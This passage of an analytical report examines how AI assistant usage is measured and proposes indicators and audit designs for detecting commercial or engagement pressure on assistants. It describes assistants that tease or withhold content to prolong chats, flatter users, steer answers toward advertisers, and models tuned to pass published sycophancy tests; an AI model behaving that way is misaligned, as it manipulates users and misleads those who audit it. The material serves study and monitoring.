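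Apptopia compares frequent users to locked-in subscribers. The comparison holds for AI apps in general, but nearly a third of frequent users cut back each month, and someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude would still count as loyal. The group's growth is also weak evidence of dependence by itself, because the group would include both a programmer who consults an assistant all day and a lonely person who talks to one all night.

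Apptopia reports that 9 to 10 percent of people who have never used AI try it each month, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. At that rate, the share of people who had never used it should have fallen from 42.3 percent to about 28 percent in four months, but it fell only to 40.3 percent. This might be because new people joined the panel, or because "never" covers only the past few months. In either case, the monthly flows are less exact than they appear.

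### Growth since 2024, and how it compares with social media

People spent 48 billion hours in generative AI apps in 2025, 3.6 times as many as in 2024, according to Sensor Tower figures in TechCrunch's *Consumers spent more on mobile apps than games in 2025*. Sensor Tower (2026) projected 36 billion hours for the first half of 2026, compared with 17.2 billion in the first half of 2025.

The firm describes this as more than doubling, which is correct, but most of the increase came in 2025. Subtracting the first half from the 2025 total leaves 30.8 billion hours for the second half. Time spent therefore rose by 79 percent from the first half of 2025 to the second, and by only about 17 percent in the following six months. (This assumes that Sensor Tower counted the same apps in both reports.)

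Much of the growth reflects new users. In the 37 countries that the OECD's team studied, the share of people visiting ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on the web rose from about 18 percent in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. Visits also became roughly 22 percent longer, rising from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to over 5.5 minutes in early 2026. This could be because companies optimized for engagement or because their assistants learned to do longer tasks.

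Assistants still account for very little of the time people spend on their phones. *AI on Mobile Skyrockets* shows Sensor Tower's figure of 5.3 trillion hours for total mobile use in 2025, so generative AI apps accounted for about 0.9 percent of that time. The average person spent 3.6 hours (216 minutes) a day on their phone, almost exactly as long as the average ChatGPT user spends on it in a month.

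ChatGPT's number of users, by contrast, is already comparable to that of the largest social networks. It reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half to reach a billion, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. There is also little sign yet that assistants are replacing social media. The title of eMarketer's *Social Media and Generative AI Apps Gained the Most Time Spent Globally* (2026) indicates that the two categories gained the most time in 2025.

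Companion apps would be the more worrying comparison, because their users often want a long conversation. The OECD's team found that Character.AI's visitors are much younger than those of other chatbots, and takes this as a sign of recreational use. An average for "AI apps" that includes companions could therefore rise because teenagers talk longer to fictional characters, even if people spend no more time with general assistants.

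### How far the firms disagree

ChatGPT's share of the market ranges from 38 to 76 percent, depending on who is counting and what they count.

| Measure of ChatGPT's share | Estimate | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users of chatbot apps, US (Apptopia) | 38.1% | April |
| People using assistants on apps or the web (Sensor Tower) | Just under 50% | March |
| Visits to generative AI websites, worldwide (Similarweb) | 52.7% | May |
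| Desktop chatbot users who visited ChatGPT, US (Comscore) | 76% | March |

These estimates are compatible. Comscore's is high because a person who visits several assistants counts toward each one, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. (The 76 percent is Blakely's 33.86 million ChatGPT visitors divided by the total of 44.4 million.) Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* points out that the apparent leader depends on the measure.

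Use of an assistant can also grow while its share falls. PPC Land reported that ChatGPT's share of web visits dropped from 76.4 percent to 52.7 percent in a year. Total visits to ChatGPT and similar sites rose by 70 percent to 9.5 billion a month, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. If both changes cover the same year, visits to ChatGPT increased by about 17 percent.

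The sources disagree more seriously about time spent on the web. Sensor Tower counted more than 67 billion visits to generative AI sites in the first quarter of 2026, totaling about 23 billion hours. That is more than 22 billion visits a month, over twice Similarweb's figure, and about 21 minutes per visit, nearly four times what the OECD's team calculated from Similarweb's data. Together, these differences put Sensor Tower's monthly hours at almost nine times the total implied by Similarweb's data.

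Part of this gap must come from definitions. Sensor Tower may count many more sites as generative AI, and the OECD's figure for visit length covers only three assistants in 37 countries. The firms may also define the end of a visit differently. If someone reads an answer and leaves the tab open during lunch, one firm might record a short visit and another a very long one. With differences this large, it would be a mistake to combine one firm's visits with another's minutes, or to infer a trend from two firms' figures.

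If Sensor Tower's figures are right, people spend more time with AI on websites than in apps. It reports 23 billion hours on the web in one quarter, while half of its six-month projection for apps is about 18 billion hours. A study of apps alone would miss more than half of the total.

Comscore has published conflicting counts of desktop visitors to AI assistants for March 2026. Comscore (2026) reported 87 million for ChatGPT, 44 million for Copilot and 30 million for Gemini. Blakely, a senior vice president at the firm, gave US desktop figures of 33.86 million, 5.02 million and 10.66 million, respectively. The higher figures are about 2.6 times as large for ChatGPT and nearly nine times as large for Copilot.

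Neither publication explains the gap. Copilot's gap may be the widest because people reach it from many Microsoft products. The OECD's team found that Copilot's visitors overlapped strongly with visitors to Bing and Microsoft's login pages, so a count that included Copilot use inside Microsoft products would be far higher than one limited to Copilot's own site.

Estimates of how intensively people use ChatGPT depend on which visitor count is used. Comscore counted 244 million desktop conversations with an average of 4.9 prompts each. That works out to about 14 prompts per person in March if there were 87 million visitors, or about 35 if there were 33.86 million.

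### Checking the estimates against companies and surveys

OpenAI counted more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to *ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje* (2026), which reported from its developer conference. In May, Sensor Tower had estimated that the mobile app had a billion monthly users. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI also counts website users. Alphabet reported 950 million monthly Gemini users in July and said that daily users had tripled in a year, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Gemini had passed a billion monthly users by October, up 350 million in a year. If daily users tripled while monthly users grew by much less, people were using Gemini on more days each month.

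Companies' counts have their own errors. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* explains in a footnote that logged-in users are counted once per account and logged-out users once per browser cookie. Someone with two accounts is therefore counted as two users. If OpenAI still counts this way, its 1.2 billion users represent fewer than 1.2 billion people.

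Double counting would also distort minutes per user and retention. Splitting one person's time between two "users" halves the minutes per user. When a logged-out visitor clears their cookies, it looks as if one person has quit and another has joined, which lowers measured retention. If more people logged in, ChatGPT's retention would appear to improve even if they used it no more than before.

OpenAI has published one figure that comes close to a cohort curve. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than in their first 28 days and had tried twice as many kinds of task. OpenAI followed a random 0.1 percent of accounts created between October 15, 2025, and May 1, 2026, with data ending on May 31. Only people who joined by the end of November could have reached six months, so this result covers people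 who signed up over about seven weeks.

The 50 percent figure could also be misleading if it leaves out people who quit. Suppose ten people join and each sends four messages a day. Six months later, eight have stopped and two send six messages a day. Those two have increased their use by 50 percent, but the group's total has fallen from 40 messages a day to 12. OpenAI excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but did not specify how it treated those who left later. Apptopia estimates that half of infrequent AI users stop in any month, so how OpenAI treated them could make a large difference.

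OpenAI's data on what people ask for are better documented. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the company had a language model classify a million messages from adults on consumer plans each month from July 2024 to September 2026. Work-related messages fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of the total, and requests for help with programming, math and data analysis fell from 13.5 to 4.6 percent. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1 percent.

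The sample leaves out business accounts, people who opted out of training, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some of the apparent fall in work use may therefore come from programmers moving to Codex and employees moving to company accounts. The 2025 study put non-work use above 70 percent by June of that year, slightly higher than the new figure for September 2026. Either the share has fallen slightly since then or the two samples differ.

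This shift can change average time even if the assistant stays the same. If a work request took someone two minutes and any other request took three, the average would rise 8 percent, from 2.48 minutes with the July 2024 shares to 2.68 with the September 2026 shares. That would account for a good part of the growth in visit length that the OECD's team found.

Surveys are most useful for checking how many people use assistants. Eurostat's 2025 survey found that just under 33 percent of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. The OECD's estimate for its own group of countries at the end of that year was 27 percent of the population, and Microsoft's was 30 percent. Eurostat's figure should be higher, because respondents could count an AI summary in a Google search and a single use in three months was enough.

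Across countries, the OECD's estimates correlated at 0.63 with Eurostat's and 0.78 with Microsoft's. This supports using the web data as a rough guide to where AI is popular, but none of these checks measured time spent. Surveys would be a poor way to measure it, since people are bad at remembering how long they spent on their phones. But surveys can show what people use an assistant for, as Kirk and colleagues' British survey did with companionship and emotional support.

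Several sources agree that the audience is getting older. In the OECD's analysis, the share of visitors aged 35 and over rose from 38 percent in early 2024 to 48 percent in early 2026. In OpenAI's data, the share of messages sent by adults under 25 fell from 39.3 percent in July 2024 to 30.6 percent in September 2026. Because older and younger people use assistants differently, this shift is another reason an average can change without any change in the product.

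### Why more minutes can mean opposite things

The average time people spend with an assistant could rise because they trust it with harder work. It could also rise because they wait longer for answers, since models that reason first can take minutes on a question that an older model answered at once. Or it could rise because some people are unable to stop, like some of those whose chat logs Moore and colleagues analyzed.

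Agents make time-spent data even harder to interpret. If someone gives an agent a task, closes the app and comes back an hour later, the app may record two minutes of use even though the agent worked for the full hour. If the person leaves the window open instead, some measurement software may record the whole hour. As more work moves to agents, a company could become much more important to its users while their measured time falls.

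Retention can change for reasons unrelated to how an assistant behaves. Huang reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate in March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, and many of them appeared to switch to Claude. OpenAI had started testing ads the month before, so anyone who saw only the retention figures might have blamed the ads.

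A change in how long the same task takes would be more informative than any of these totals. In a hypothetical case, people take a different amount of time to complete the same tax form with an assistant's help after an update, but their forms are as accurate as before.

| | Before the update | After, if the model is slower | After, if replies prolong the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 3 | 3 | 6 |
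| Minutes waiting | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes reading and typing | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Total minutes | 6 | 9 | 11 |

Total time rises in both cases, but only the second update makes people send more messages and read more text for the same result. An analytics firm that reported only session length could not tell the two increases apart.

Timing can also help show whether a new version makes people stay longer. If it does, the increase should start with the version's release, appear among people doing the same kinds of task, and not appear at rival assistants. The ChatGPT teasers of March 2026 would have been a good test case because they appeared suddenly and OpenAI announced a fix within about two weeks. Comscore's average of 4.9 prompts per conversation covers that month, but it combines the days with teasers and the days after the fix. Daily figures for ChatGPT and Gemini from February to April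 could show whether people sent more messages while ChatGPT's responses included teasers.

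## Indicators to track and how to test them

To tell whether an assistant has begun to serve advertisers or its owner's growth at users' expense, a monitor needs pressure, target, behavior and outcome indicators, measured the same way for years. Usage figures alone can't show this. A monitor who records only bad signs will always find some, so each of the twelve indicators in the table has a reading that would suggest decay and one that would count against it.

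| Layer | Indicator and measure | Data source | How often | Suggests decay | Counts against decay | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Ad share: ad revenue divided by total revenue | Company statements and filings | Quarterly | Share climbs year after year | Share stays flat or falls | Holiday shopping inflates one quarter |
| Pressure | Commitments: exact wording of ad policies and model rules | Saved copies of company pages | Weekly | A promise narrows or disappears | A promise gains an outside check | The text has moved to another page |
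| Target | Release criteria: results that can approve or block a new version | System cards, research papers, court records | Every release | Return visits or revenue help decide | A published harm threshold blocks a release | The company tracks a number but doesn't use it to decide |
| Target | Staff goals: growth targets and any limits attached | Internal documents, testimony | As evidence appears | Targets for use with no limit on harm | Targets for finished tasks or later satisfaction | Growth comes from new countries |
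| Behavior | Ad load and labels: ads per 100 finished tasks, and share of people who recognize them as ads | Test accounts, small user studies | Monthly; labels after each redesign | More ads, and fewer people recognize them | Steady load, high recognition | Seasonal advertising |
| Behavior | Sponsor mentions: how often answers name an advertiser, compared with unadvertised rivals | Matched accounts | Before and after campaigns | Only the advertiser gains | No gain in a test large enough to find one | The advertiser's publicity elsewhere |
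| Behavior | Bait rate: share of replies that withhold or tease something | Replies from the app, read by people | Monthly and after updates | Rate rises | Rate falls and tasks take no more messages | Coders count useful offers as bait |
| Behavior | Sycophancy score: share of flawed plans and false claims the assistant endorses | Public and private test prompts | Every release | Share rises | Share falls, and the assistant still agrees with users who are right | A different model judges the replies |
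| Behavior | Ease of opting out: steps needed to turn off ads, personalization or reminders, and features lost | Recorded walkthroughs | Quarterly | More steps or bigger losses | One lasting switch, no loss | A redesign moves every setting |
| Behavior | Free–paid gap: accuracy and limits on the same tasks | Free and paid accounts | Monthly | The free service gets worse | Both services improve | Paying users get a new model first |
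| Outcome | Purchases: price, quality, returns and regret | Volunteers' receipts and follow-up surveys | Twice a year | Users pay more for the same quality | Users pay less or regret less | General price rises |
| Outcome | Dependence: survey scores and failed attempts to cut back | Long-term panels, randomized trials | Twice a year | Scores rise after a product change | Scores stay level as use grows | Lonelier people start using assistants |

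Researchers who measure ChatGPT's behavior soon will have a baseline from a time when ads still brought in little of OpenAI's income.

The gap between free and paid service can grow even when both improve. If the free version's accuracy on a set of tasks rises from 70 to 72 percent and the paid version's from 75 to 85, the gap grows from 5 points to 13, but nobody is worse off. A monitor should report both accuracy levels and worry most if the free version's falls.

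The number of clicks needed to opt out of ads doesn't measure what users lose by doing so. If OpenAI took more tools away from free users who turn off ads, opting out would be harder even if the number of clicks stayed the same.

### A test of answer independence

The main outside audits of ChatGPT's ads did not test answer independence. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, give a definition that such a test could use. They define commercial influence as the change that a commercial intervention makes to what the system would otherwise have produced. For a single brand, that is

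influence = P(brand recommended with the intervention) − P(brand recommended without it)

Outsiders never see the answer that ChatGPT would have given if an advertiser hadn't paid, so they have to estimate the second probability from comparable accounts, dates and brands. A test could work like this:

1. Choose several hundred questions that different brands could reasonably answer, and fix the wording in advance.
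2. Create free accounts with the same age, location and memory settings, then turn ads off in a randomly chosen half.
3. Put the same questions to both groups at the same times, for several weeks before the advertiser's campaign and several weeks after it starts.
4. Track the advertiser and several similar rivals that aren't advertising on ChatGPT.
5. Strip the ads, dates and account details from the saved replies, and give them in random order to coders who don't know which group a reply came from. This is blind coding. The coders record which brands each reply names, which it recommends and in what order.

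Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used similar matching in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X, each controlled by a language model playing one of 14 personas. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, and the researchers varied one detail that X could see, such as age. A ChatGPT test would vary the ad setting instead.

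Here are some invented results for a tent maker that starts advertising in March:

| Share of answers that name the brand | Ads on, before | Ads on, after | Ads off, before | Ads off, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent maker | 20% | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Average unadvertised rival | 20% | 21% | 20% | 21% |

The tent maker gained 5 points more than its rivals in accounts with ads and 2 points more in accounts without them. About 3 points of the increase therefore depend on the account having ads, which would be hard to reconcile with answer independence.

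The other 2 points of the increase appeared even among people who saw no ads. Training on completed sales could cause this, and only the comparison with the earlier period would show it. But the tent maker may have launched a new product in March, and ChatGPT may have found reviews of it on the web. The researchers could ask Claude, which carries no ads, the same questions. If Claude also started naming the tent maker more often, publicity would be the more likely explanation.

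Rivals are an imperfect control because an answer has room for only a few brands. If the tent maker pushes a rival out, subtracting the rival's loss makes the effect look bigger than it is. Researchers should report the tent maker's change and the rivals' change separately, as well as the difference.

Researchers also need to know when an advertiser's campaign started. The advertiser could tell them, but it would be better to recruit, say, 40 small businesses that plan to advertise and randomly choose 20 to start first. Random timing would make it unlikely that product launches or seasonal demand explained the result. This test would not show how OpenAI treats its largest advertisers, which have far more influence.

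#### When free and paid accounts use different models

Free accounts with ads turned off make the best comparison group because they are on the same plan as the accounts with ads. Researchers should still check that both groups get the same model, and should use only text questions that fit within the lower of the two groups' message limits.

If they have to use paid accounts instead, they should compare the change in how often each model names the tent maker after the campaign starts. Comparing the rates directly could mislead, since a paid model might name the tent maker in 30 percent of answers and a free one in 20 percent simply because the models differ. If the paid model goes from 30 to 31 percent and the free one from 20 to 24, the free model's extra gain is 3 percentage points.

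The comparison works only if the model on each plan stays the same throughout the test. Researchers should record the model name with every reply and restart the comparison if the name changes. If both plans offer the same model, the researchers should use it, although the company could still give the two plans different system prompts or search tools.

### How many replies the test needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in brand mentions from 20 to 23 percent between two groups of replies. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80 percent chance (the test's power) of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of replies needed in each group is approximately

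n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.23,

n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

A five-point rise would need only about 1,100 replies per group, but a one-point rise would need more than 25,000.

The full test needs more replies because it compares two changes, and each of the four sets of replies adds random error. To detect an extra three-point rise in the accounts with ads, researchers would need about 5,700 replies in each set, or roughly 23,000 in total. Subtracting the rivals' changes can add more error, though averaging over several rivals reduces this. Coders can count the rivals in the same replies, so researchers don't need to collect extra ones.

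These figures assume that the replies are independent, and replies from one account usually aren't, since an account's history or location can influence all of them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of replies per account and ρ is how strongly they resemble each other. If ρ is 0.02 (an invented figure), the simple two-group test needs about 155 accounts per group with 30 replies each, or 4,650 replies. With 300 replies from each account, it needs about 68 accounts and more than 20,000 replies. Adding accounts is therefore much more efficient than asking each one more questions. A similar problem arises with the questions, because a thousand answers about tents reveal very little about mattresses.

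A result of "no difference" needs a margin of error. If the simple test found the brand in 20 percent of replies in both groups, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +2 points. OpenAI could fairly say the test found no large effect, but not that ads had no effect.

Counting brand names also covers only the most visible kind of influence. Qiu and Mei describe three others: favorable framing, steering people toward a particular action, and gradually changing what they want. In one of their examples, someone asks about fatigue, and sponsorship from the supplement industry leads the assistant to discuss vitamin deficiencies instead of lifestyle changes, without naming a brand. Coders could catch some of this by also recording whether the reply suggests buying anything and whether it mentions a free alternative.

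### Finding the cause of a change

A change in an assistant's answers could come from training, the system prompt, retrieval (the web pages and other material the assistant looks up) or the interface. Researchers can separate these causes by adding one part of the product at a time.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Old and new versions of the model, through the API, with no system prompt or search | Training |
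| The new model by itself and in the app, with search off | The system prompt, memory or other instructions in the app |
| The app with search off and with search on | Retrieval |
| The same saved replies, shown to people in the old and new designs | The interface |

The first comparison assumes that the API and the app use the same model version, which outsiders can't always confirm. Timing helps too, as it did with ChatGPT's teasers in March 2026.

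Sometimes two causes work only in combination. In this invented example, a company replaces both its model and its system prompt, and the bait rate rises from 2 to 12 percent:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 3% |
| New model | 3% | 12% |

Neither the new model nor the new prompt has much effect by itself. The new prompt brings out a tendency in the new model, so it would be wrong to blame only one of them. A company can easily test all four combinations of model and prompt, but outsiders usually see only the old model with the old prompt and the new model with the new prompt.

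To test retrieval, researchers can save a set of web pages and give the same pages to both versions. If the difference disappears, the pages or their ranking probably caused it. Finding out why the ranking changed is harder because, as Qiu and Mei note, outside auditors usually can't see a company's search index or ranking scores. An agent's choice of tool can matter even more. An agent that searches only Expedia will never consider a room listed only on Booking.com, however fairly it compares the results.

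Even a clear technical cause doesn't show who is responsible. Qiu and Mei point out that paid advertising, a company's preference for its own products and manipulation by outsiders can look alike in an assistant's answers. They cite an experiment in which manipulated web pages made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. A seller could do this without paying or telling the assistant's company. Better security might reduce this kind of manipulation, but labels would do little to stop it.

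### Avoiding false alarms

With twelve indicators, some will look bad by chance. If a monitor tests each one monthly at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Over a year, the monitor should expect about seven false alarms. (This assumes that the tests are independent. Some of the indicators, such as revenue shares and policy wording, don't call for a statistical test at all.)

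One remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test by dividing the 5 percent significance level by twelve. This keeps the monthly chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, but the simple brand test would then need about 5,150 replies per group instead of 2,900.

An approach that requires less testing is to repeat only the test that gave a bad result, using new questions and accounts, and to count the result only if it recurs. A false alarm would then have to happen twice, which lowers the monthly chance of one across all twelve indicators to about 3 percent. However, a real change would also have to show up twice. If each test has an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the chance that both do is only 64 percent, so the second test should be larger.

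Researchers also need to decide beforehand which users they will analyze separately. Morosini and colleagues found that changing a demographic detail had little effect on average, but moved results in different directions for different personas. Individual personas showed about twice as many significant effects as chance would predict, which is good evidence that some of the effects were real. Roughly half could still be flukes, so researchers should repeat the test before publicizing an alarming result from a single subgroup.

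Finally, a monitor should set the smallest change worth reacting to. In a large enough sample, a rise from 20.0 to 20.3 percent would be statistically significant but might make no practical difference to users. Agreement between different indicators is more persuasive than a change in one. For example, a rise in sponsor mentions would be much more worrying if the company had just started choosing versions of the assistant based on completed sales and shoppers were paying more for the same quality.

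### Who could supply the data

Outside researchers can run automated audits without waiting for a company to act or a new law to pass, though Morosini's team worked with a law clinic to check that collecting data from X was legal. Audits can directly test commercial influence on answers, but they can't show what a company rewards in training or how it chooses between versions of its assistant.

Embedded assessors, who work inside a company with much more access than outsiders, could examine those choices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each with an agreed scope. These organizations are known mainly for work on AI safety and how models behave internally, so the companies would probably have to add commercial influence to the assessors'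 assignments. Both companies can redact some information, and a company might well consider the role of revenue in its release decisions confidential.

#### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. Its main concern was children and teenagers, but the first topic it listed was how the companies "monetize user engagement".

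The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) seeks more detail about commercial pressure than any published data provides. It requires companies to report monthly revenue from each source since January 2022, plans to make chats longer or more frequent, and any link they have drawn between engagement and income. They must also report what they tell users about paid or sponsored outputs. For time spent, they must give the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile, which would reveal a small group of very heavy users that an average would hide. A company official must swear to the answers.

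By June 2026 the FTC had begun receiving data, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, expected to publish a report "sometime next year," according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. Such studies usually take about five years. The public won't see most of the detail, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. Anthropic and Microsoft did not receive orders. The orders concern AI companions, so they may not cover someone who asks ChatGPT which mattress to buy.

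The FTC is separately investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential AI risks (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). This investigation may be unrelated to advertising.

#### California's laws

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, will provide almost no data on commercial or engagement pressure. From July 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots must report how often they refer users to crisis services and how they handle users' suicidal thoughts. The reports may include only that information, according to LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). A California Legislature analysis shows that an earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, but lawmakers dropped both provisions.

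Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second, more extensive law, SB 1119, on September 10, 2026, with support from OpenAI (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), it covers users under 18. From July 2027, companies must label any ads shown to these users and may not target ads using personal information from their chats, except for an interest in a product that the child mentions in the current session. Companies must also turn notifications off by default and take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from flattering children excessively or suggesting that they need to return often.

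The law also revives the idea of independent audits. Large companies must have one by January 2029 and publish a summary, but the full report stays confidential. OpenAI already tries to keep ads away from minors, so the rules on flattery and return visits may affect ChatGPT more than the rules on ads. Adults gain little directly unless a company doesn't determine its users' ages, in which case it must apply the children's protections to everyone.

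#### Europe's ad-transparency rules

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its first such designation of a chatbot, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI had four months to comply. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026) gives the deadline as the end of December, while *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026) gives it as January 2027. By both dates, the extra duties did not yet apply in early December.

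Once they do, Article 39 of the act will require OpenAI to keep a public library of the ads it shows in the EU, with a record of who paid for each one and when it ran. Researchers could use it to find when a campaign started and check that the rivals in their test weren't advertising.

The act is less useful for detecting bias in the answers themselves, because it defines an advertisement as something a service presents in return for payment "specifically for promoting that information." If OpenAI sold a place in an answer, the definition would probably cover it. If its model learned to favor certain shops because their customers complete more purchases, nobody would have paid for any particular mention, so the library would not list those mentions.

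### How companies can game a published metric

TikTok shows how a company can satisfy a rule while the problem behind it continues. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) simulated three pairs of TikTok users, each a minor and an adult with the same interests, and collected 7,095 videos over ten days. European law bans profiling-based advertising to minors, and the formal ads the minors saw showed no sign of profiling. But promotional videos outside the legal definition of advertising closely matched the minors' interests, five to eight times as strongly as formal ads matched the adults' interests. Three pairs is a small sample, and TikTok may not have intended this, but a monitor who counted only formal ads would have missed it.

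An assistant company could improve its published numbers in similar ways. Suppose ChatGPT showed 10 ads per 100 replies and OpenAI then split each answer into two shorter replies. The rate would fall to 5 per 100, though users would see the same number of ads per task. Counting ads per finished task avoids this. A company could also lower its bait rate by replacing teasers with long strings of ordinary questions, so a monitor should check how many messages a task takes.

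A model that disagreed with everyone could score well on a sycophancy test because it would rarely endorse a bad plan, but it would also reject good ones. The test therefore needs to include users who are right as well as users who are wrong.

Companies can also train on the test itself, intentionally or not. A monitor can publish some prompts so that others can check the method, keep the rest private, and compare results on the two sets. If a model's endorsement of flawed plans falls from 20 to 5 percent on the public prompts but only from 20 to 15 percent on equally difficult private ones, most of the apparent improvement is specific to the public test. The monitor should replace the private prompts regularly, because a company can read every question sent to its service.

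It might also recognize the test accounts and treat them differently. Chats donated by ordinary users would provide a check, although donors aren't typical either. None of this requires bad faith. OpenAI both trained and tested GPT-4o on thumbs ratings in April 2025.
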